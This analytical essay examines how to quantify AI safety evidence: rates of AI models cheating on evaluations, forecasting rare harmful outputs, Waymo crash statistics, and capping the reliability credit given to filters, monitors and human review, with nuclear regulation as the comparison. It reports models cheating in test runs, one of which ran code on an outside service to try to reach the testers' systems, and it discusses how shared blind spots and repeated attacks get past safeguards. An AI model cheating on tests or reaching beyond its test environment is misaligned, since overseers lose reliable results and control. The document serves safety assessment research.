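Different tests of the same behaviour also disagree widely. AISI found attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, audited every transcript, and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The NIST and Kouremetis audits used different models and tasks, and NIST's percentage was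 of all logs while Kouremetis's was of passes only, so both figures could be right. A third party would need those details to make much use of either figure.

AISI's most alarming case came from a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. AISI had not meant to include impossible tasks in the test, but real users will certainly set some.

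### Forecasting failures too rare to see

For behaviour much rarer than this, such as giving usable instructions for a chemical weapon, a developer may see no failures in testing and still expect some among billions of queries. Jones and colleagues try to forecast these failures from near misses, which are queries that got a safe answer but had some chance of a harmful one. That chance might be 1 in 10,000, and testers can measure it by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to words.

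The method takes the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, p, and converts each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The analysts fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

As a simplified example with two data points, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, which gives a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would therefore have reason to worry about queries that nobody had written yet.

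Many small chances also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a real improvement on counting failures, since 900 answers without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 195, at 99% confidence.

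But the forecasts can be very wrong. For the worst query, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Forecasts of how many queries would routinely cause the behaviour were more accurate, typically wrong by a factor of six or seven.

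Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence or keyword. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, and attackers will try to make that assumption false. Like a reliability growth model, the method extends a trend beyond the observed range, but analysts can use it before any failure has occurred.

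A separate line of research tries to calculate rare probabilities from inside the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a model will produce a particular token, which is a word or piece of a word. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for sampling those inputs more often than they would normally occur. If the search finds none, the estimate tends to fall to zero. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network and calculates how often numbers drawn from that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each observed internal state into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 observations yield a million combinations.

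That method treats the two parts as independent, the same assumption that makes redundant reactor channels look more reliable than they are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that here it tends to overestimate rare events, which is the safer error. Their alternative estimates a tiny probability as the product of larger ones. To reach one in a million, for instance, it might use six stages, each keeping the most promising tenth of the internal states, then copying and slightly altering them.

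For events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the new method was less biased. It did better than the older method in models with one and four layers, and about as well in a model with two. The older method can still be the better choice if underestimates are much worse than overestimates. Either would be very useful in a safety case if it worked on a large model, but so far the evidence covers only very small models and single tokens. A failure such as an agent deleting a file that another team needs involves more than one token.

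### What 270 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars have by far the most field data of any AI system with a safety role. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance.

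By June 2026, the ride-hailing company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national death rate, about three deaths would be expected in that distance. If there had been none, the confidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the national one would be just under 95%, and a single death would reduce it to 79%. The national rate also includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's analysis covers cars on city streets.

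The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes in which anyone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 182 events are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against an expected 58, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

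These are crash rates, not software failure rates. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 182 include some that no driver could have avoided. The rates also depend on what counts as a crash. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, judged that only 22% of 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies were serious enough that police would normally have recorded them.

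The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain is planning a higher standard. In a statement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Lightwood (2026) says automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo notes that a crash rate for sober drivers alone is difficult to produce because nobody records how many miles they drive.

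**New routes.** Waymo needs to adjust its human benchmark for where its cars drive, and does, because the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. But it still has little evidence from a city when it starts driving there. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis only in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without one. None of the cities in the analysis has much snow, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars would drive in it.

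The 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires reliability evidence to come from the version being assessed and calls for some road testing of every new version. Waymo replies, correctly, that recent miles dominate the total and that separating the miles by version would weaken the statistics. The fleet had covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025 (Chowdhry, 2026), so more than a third of the total came in the following six months.

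Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, one unchanged version of its software would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, the distance without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of one per 92 million miles. If Waymo changed the software every six weeks (a hypothetical interval), each version would drive about 24 million miles. Without a death, that would show with the same confidence only that the rate is no higher than one per 8 million miles. Six weeks is long enough to compare injury crashes, since one would expect about 90 at the human rate and 16 at Waymo's. Frequent updates therefore have little effect on the evidence about common crashes but remove most of the evidence about the rarest ones.

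### Adding prior beliefs to the mileage

One way to keep some credit after an update is to start from what engineers already believe about the design. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose. In a simple version, engineers have confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. They want to be confident that it is below a weaker limit p, such as the human rate. The worst case puts the good possibility exactly at g and all the doubt just above p. After n miles without a death,

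confidence = 1 / (1 + ((1 − θ)/θ) × e^(−n(p − g)))

With a goal of one death per billion miles, reaching 95% confidence that the cars beat the human rate takes:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

A 50% prior belief in the design therefore does not reduce the required distance, because 297 million miles is more than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required without any prior belief. A 90% belief cuts the distance by nearly three-quarters, but somebody has to justify the 90% for each new version with evidence other than the same road miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that naive attempts to be conservative can be over-optimistic. It also shows how to use the knowledge that a car has moved to an easier environment, which would help a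 fleet moving from San Francisco to Phoenix but not the reverse.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn also fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, which are occasions when a human test driver took over. They thought such models could help plan tests. The 2020 paper describes the trend as unsuitable for safety claims. The number of takeovers may fall because the car has fewer minor hesitations, even if rare fatal mistakes are as frequent as before.

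Language models change faster than cars, and sometimes by more. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Two Gemini 4 models, covered in Gray Swan reports dated six days apart, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0%. Changing the instructions can also change the rate. In Kouremetis's experiment, a stern warning against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it for four of the models. A result for one model with one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to the next. Repeating 46,050 runs after each change takes only an afternoon of computing, but people must then review another 46 or so false alarms and check that the judge can still recognise the new model's ways of cheating.

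## Whether to cap the credit given to AI safeguards

Developers usually put several safeguards around an AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that checks the system's answers or actions, and human review. A safety case has to include an assumed failure rate for each safeguard, and every new model can make the old rate wrong. A regulator could limit how low the assumed rate can be, as ONR did with protection software.

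Under such a rule, a safety case could not assume that any one safeguard misses fewer than, say, 1 in 10 dangerous events, unless the developer specifically justified a lower figure. ONR's limit for a single computer-based system, 1 in 10,000, would hardly constrain AI safeguards, because even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest failed against 0.3% of attacks, 30 times that limit. ONR's treatment of ordinary control systems is a closer precedent. Without the full two-leg procedure, a safety case can claim a failure probability no lower than 0.3 for each of these systems, and no lower than about 0.1 for all of them together.

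Perhaps nobody has yet set out this idea in full for AI, but related advice exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, as helpful for general-purpose AI. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) advise against relying exclusively on any one layer, however robust, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their paper is not formal guidance and gives no figure for the credit a layer deserves.

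### Three safeguards that each stop nine in ten

Suppose an AI system would cause 1,000 dangerous events a year without safeguards, and that a filter, a monitor and human review each stop 90% of them. If the three fail independently, one event a year gets past all of them (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same events, 100 a year get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

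The truth is probably somewhere in between. In this table, each safeguard still misses 10% of events, but some events are of a kind that all three miss:

| Events that all three miss for a shared reason | Events that get through, per 1,000 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 10 |

In the 1% row, only a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, yet all three safeguards fail together 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would reduce these joint failures only from about 11 to about 10 in 1,000.

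Machine-learning systems can have large blind spots of this kind. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) includes results for a program that tracked pedestrians in video. The program missed about 24% of their appearances in individual frames, and 22% of the pedestrians went untracked for more than four-fifths of their time in view. Each pedestrian appeared in about 240 frames on average, so if misses had been independent from frame to frame, practically nobody would have gone unnoticed for long. Looking again with the same program therefore helped much less than it would have if the misses had been independent.

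Human review is not a separate layer of protection if reviewers see only what the monitor has flagged, because they cannot catch anything it missed. If the monitor flags 90% of dangerous events and reviewers act correctly on 90% of those, the two together stop 81%. The monitor alone would stop 90% if it automatically blocked everything it flagged, but it would also block more harmless events.

A cap on each safeguard would still let a developer list ten of them and claim a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 billion. ONR's rule on adding up small credits would prevent this. Under that rule, the filter, the monitor and the reviewers would together get credit for about 1 in 10, so the developer would have to plan for 100 dangerous events a year instead of one. If one a year is the most anyone can tolerate, the remaining factor of 100 has to come from a safeguard with a much fuller justification,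 or from giving the system less power to do harm.

The starting figure of 1,000 needs the same care. If developers count only the dangerous events that remain after the model has refused most bad requests, they have already taken credit for its training to refuse, so they can't also list that training as a safeguard. An AI system can also increase the demands on other equipment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI tool that advises a plant to do less maintenance on its turbine. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system has to act more often.

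### Nuclear regulators on AI components

The three regulators' paper states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". ONR's consultants, Adelard, came to a similar view in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), which states that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

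Much of their argument is about testing. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as pressures just below and just above a trip limit, because the program behaves predictably in between, but an AI model can go wrong far from any boundary. Developers also tend to split one data set into training and test parts. Good test results then show that the model fits the data, but they will not reveal that some kind of event is missing from the whole set.

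The point about boundaries is weaker than it looks, because statistical testing on a random sample of real demands bounds the failure rate however erratically the model behaves between the test cases. The data problem is more serious, because it means the sample may not be representative. The shortage of people to judge the results is also more serious, since Adelard expects that in most applications people will need to review each test of an AI model.

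Both legs of the British safety argument are also harder to establish for AI. Production excellence depends on established good practice, and AI development changes too quickly for any definition of good practice to last. Independent checks on a trained model are mostly limited to testing it from the outside.

Adelard therefore looks for safety in the equipment around the model, and describes three kinds of monitor:

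- An environment monitor checks that the inputs are of the kind the model was built for. With images or text, the monitor usually has to learn this from the model's own training data, so it can inherit the same gaps.
- A health monitor watches the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty. It is normally part of the model or depends on the model's outputs. Many models produce a "confidence value", which Adelard says nobody should treat as a probability or use in reliability calculations.
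- A behaviour monitor keeps outputs within limits known to be safe, such as a maximum valve opening. It can be very simple, but tight limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

Of these safeguards, only the behaviour monitor can easily be independent of the model. A flat cap of 1 in 10 may be too generous for a monitor trained on the same data as the model, and is certainly too strict for a mechanical stop on a valve.

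Adelard expects that a person will have to take over when a monitor raises an alarm, because a conventional system usually can't do the AI's job. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop checking an AI system if they find it is usually right. Human review may therefore deserve less credit as the AI improves.

A companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades the risk of an AI system by how much its failures would affect safety and whether anyone would detect them. It leaves out how often failures happen, because this may be hard to determine. The route map lists how much monitors and guards can reduce risk as a research question, and a cap would be a provisional answer. Adelard expects the first low-integrity uses of AI within about five years and more critical ones in three to ten.

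### Two trial uses

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and companies worked through two proposed uses of AI before anyone applied for approval. In one, an AI component would inspect X-ray-type images of welds. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. By the usual formula, the component would have to detect such defects in 29 test images without a miss to show that it meets this target.

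The AI component would therefore earn a credit of 1 in 10. Ordinary statistics can support a modest figure like this for a narrow task with a clear right answer, so the regulators' statement that no method exists is too sweeping for such tasks. But even 29 good examples of bad welds may be hard to find, because manufacturers make few of them.

A radiographer would review every image in which the AI found a defect needing action, but only a sample of those it cleared. Suppose the sample is one in ten, and the radiographer finds 90% of the defects in it. The review then catches 9% of the AI's misses, which lowers the overall miss rate only from 10% to 9.1%. Such sampling is useful mainly for noticing that the AI has become worse.

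The other trial covered radioactive waste and included a system that picks out particular items by their appearance so that they can go to the right disposal route. The AI currently detects about 80% of them. A gamma detector, which uses no AI, then checks how radioactive the chosen items are. Because it measures radiation rather than appearance, it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI. But if it checks only items the AI has chosen, it can catch a wrong choice but not a missed item. Misses may be harmless if the items stay in the more strictly controlled waste stream, but serious if they go elsewhere.

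The trials revealed no fundamental conflict between these uses and existing regulation, although ONR says the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all of this holds. If a model has much more dangerous abilities than current ones, the developer could argue that effective safeguards are in place, but the case then depends on how often those safeguards fail.

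Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a different kind of case, which argues that a model cannot cause a particular harm, in this example through cyber misuse. They followed Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method in which each step of the argument should follow deductively from the claims below it. The only doubt is then about the claims at the bottom, but it adds up. If a case needs five such claims and assessors are 95% sure of each, they can be only 77% sure of all five if the claims are independent, and could be as little as 75% sure if they are not.

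Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, though trying to do so can improve the case. They also proposed a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, with language models filling every expert role. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data can share a mistaken view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

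Developers can also describe a safeguard's reliability without a number, for example by saying that a monitor is helpful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That would be a fair warning against depending on the monitor alone, but a safety case that counted it as a second or third line would still need its failure rate.

Doubt about a safeguard's failure rate is the best argument for a cap. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a filter misses only 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, but accept a 10% chance that it stops none of them. They can then claim a failure probability no lower than about 1 in 10, according to the formula that Bishop and colleagues derived for protection software. A few successful tests rule out this worst case for a reactor, but it is more realistic for a filter, because somebody may discover a new kind of request that the filter always misses, which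 past tests would not have included.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The biggest difference between nuclear protection systems and AI safeguards is deliberate attack. An attacker can keep altering a request until it gets past the safeguard, whereas nobody does this with plant faults. A cap on the credit given for a low failure rate per attempt therefore has to be combined with a way to limit attempts, such as suspending accounts. Otherwise, even a cautious figure will make the safeguard look safer than it is.

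A cap may be stricter than necessary for ordinary mistakes, though, because AI developers can often test all their safeguards together. If none of 4,603 representative dangerous events gets past the whole set, the developer can claim with 99% confidence that the combined failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Limiting the developer to a claim of 1 in 10 would then be unreasonable for accidents of the kinds tested, though still reasonable for attacks.

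Demands on AI safeguards are also harder to list. A reactor has a catalogue of plant faults built up over decades, but a general-purpose model can cause harm in ways that nobody has written down. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that a safety case may leave out important risks, and suggests that outside experts write a competing "risk case". Capping the credit for known safeguards does not address dangers that no safeguard was designed to stop.

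A cap also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if an outcome counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes the calculated risk infinite. The paper suggests using the British principle that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, developers would have to show that they had taken every reasonable precaution, even if they had met a numerical target.

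ONR's limit works partly because a nuclear operator who needs a stronger claim can add a simple hardware system. Adelard explains that this is difficult with AI because if a conventional system could work out the right answer, the operator would use it instead. But a backup doesn't always have to do the same job as the AI. A fence can confine a robot, and an agent without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong one. Engineers can also check an AI-generated design by conventional means before they build anything, so the AI can fail most of the time without causing harm. A chatbot that gives advice on any subject is much harder to limit in these ways, so a cap might leave its developer with no practical way to support a strong claim.

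A fixed cap on credit, like ONR's limit, gives developers little reason to improve their evidence. One alternative is to measure each safeguard and base its credit on the result, which would reward better controls. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (2025) compares three security controls for language models under controlled attacks, combining a risk model with simulation and cost-benefit analysis. However, its results cover only the attacks in the experiment.

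ONR's trials begin with strict controls where the AI's reliability is very uncertain and relax them as operating experience shows which are unnecessary. A cap could work the same way. A new safeguard might be credited with a failure probability of 0.3 at first, and 0.1 once independent testers had run 44 dangerous test cases without a miss, which is enough for 99% confidence in the lower figure. A figure below 0.1 would require tests of all the safeguards together, or a simple limit that does not depend on AI. Safeguards that share training data, an underlying model or a reviewer would count as one, since a developer could otherwise split a filter in two and claim the credit twice. The figure would return to 0.3 whenever the model or the safeguard changed substantially, until the testers had repeated their work.
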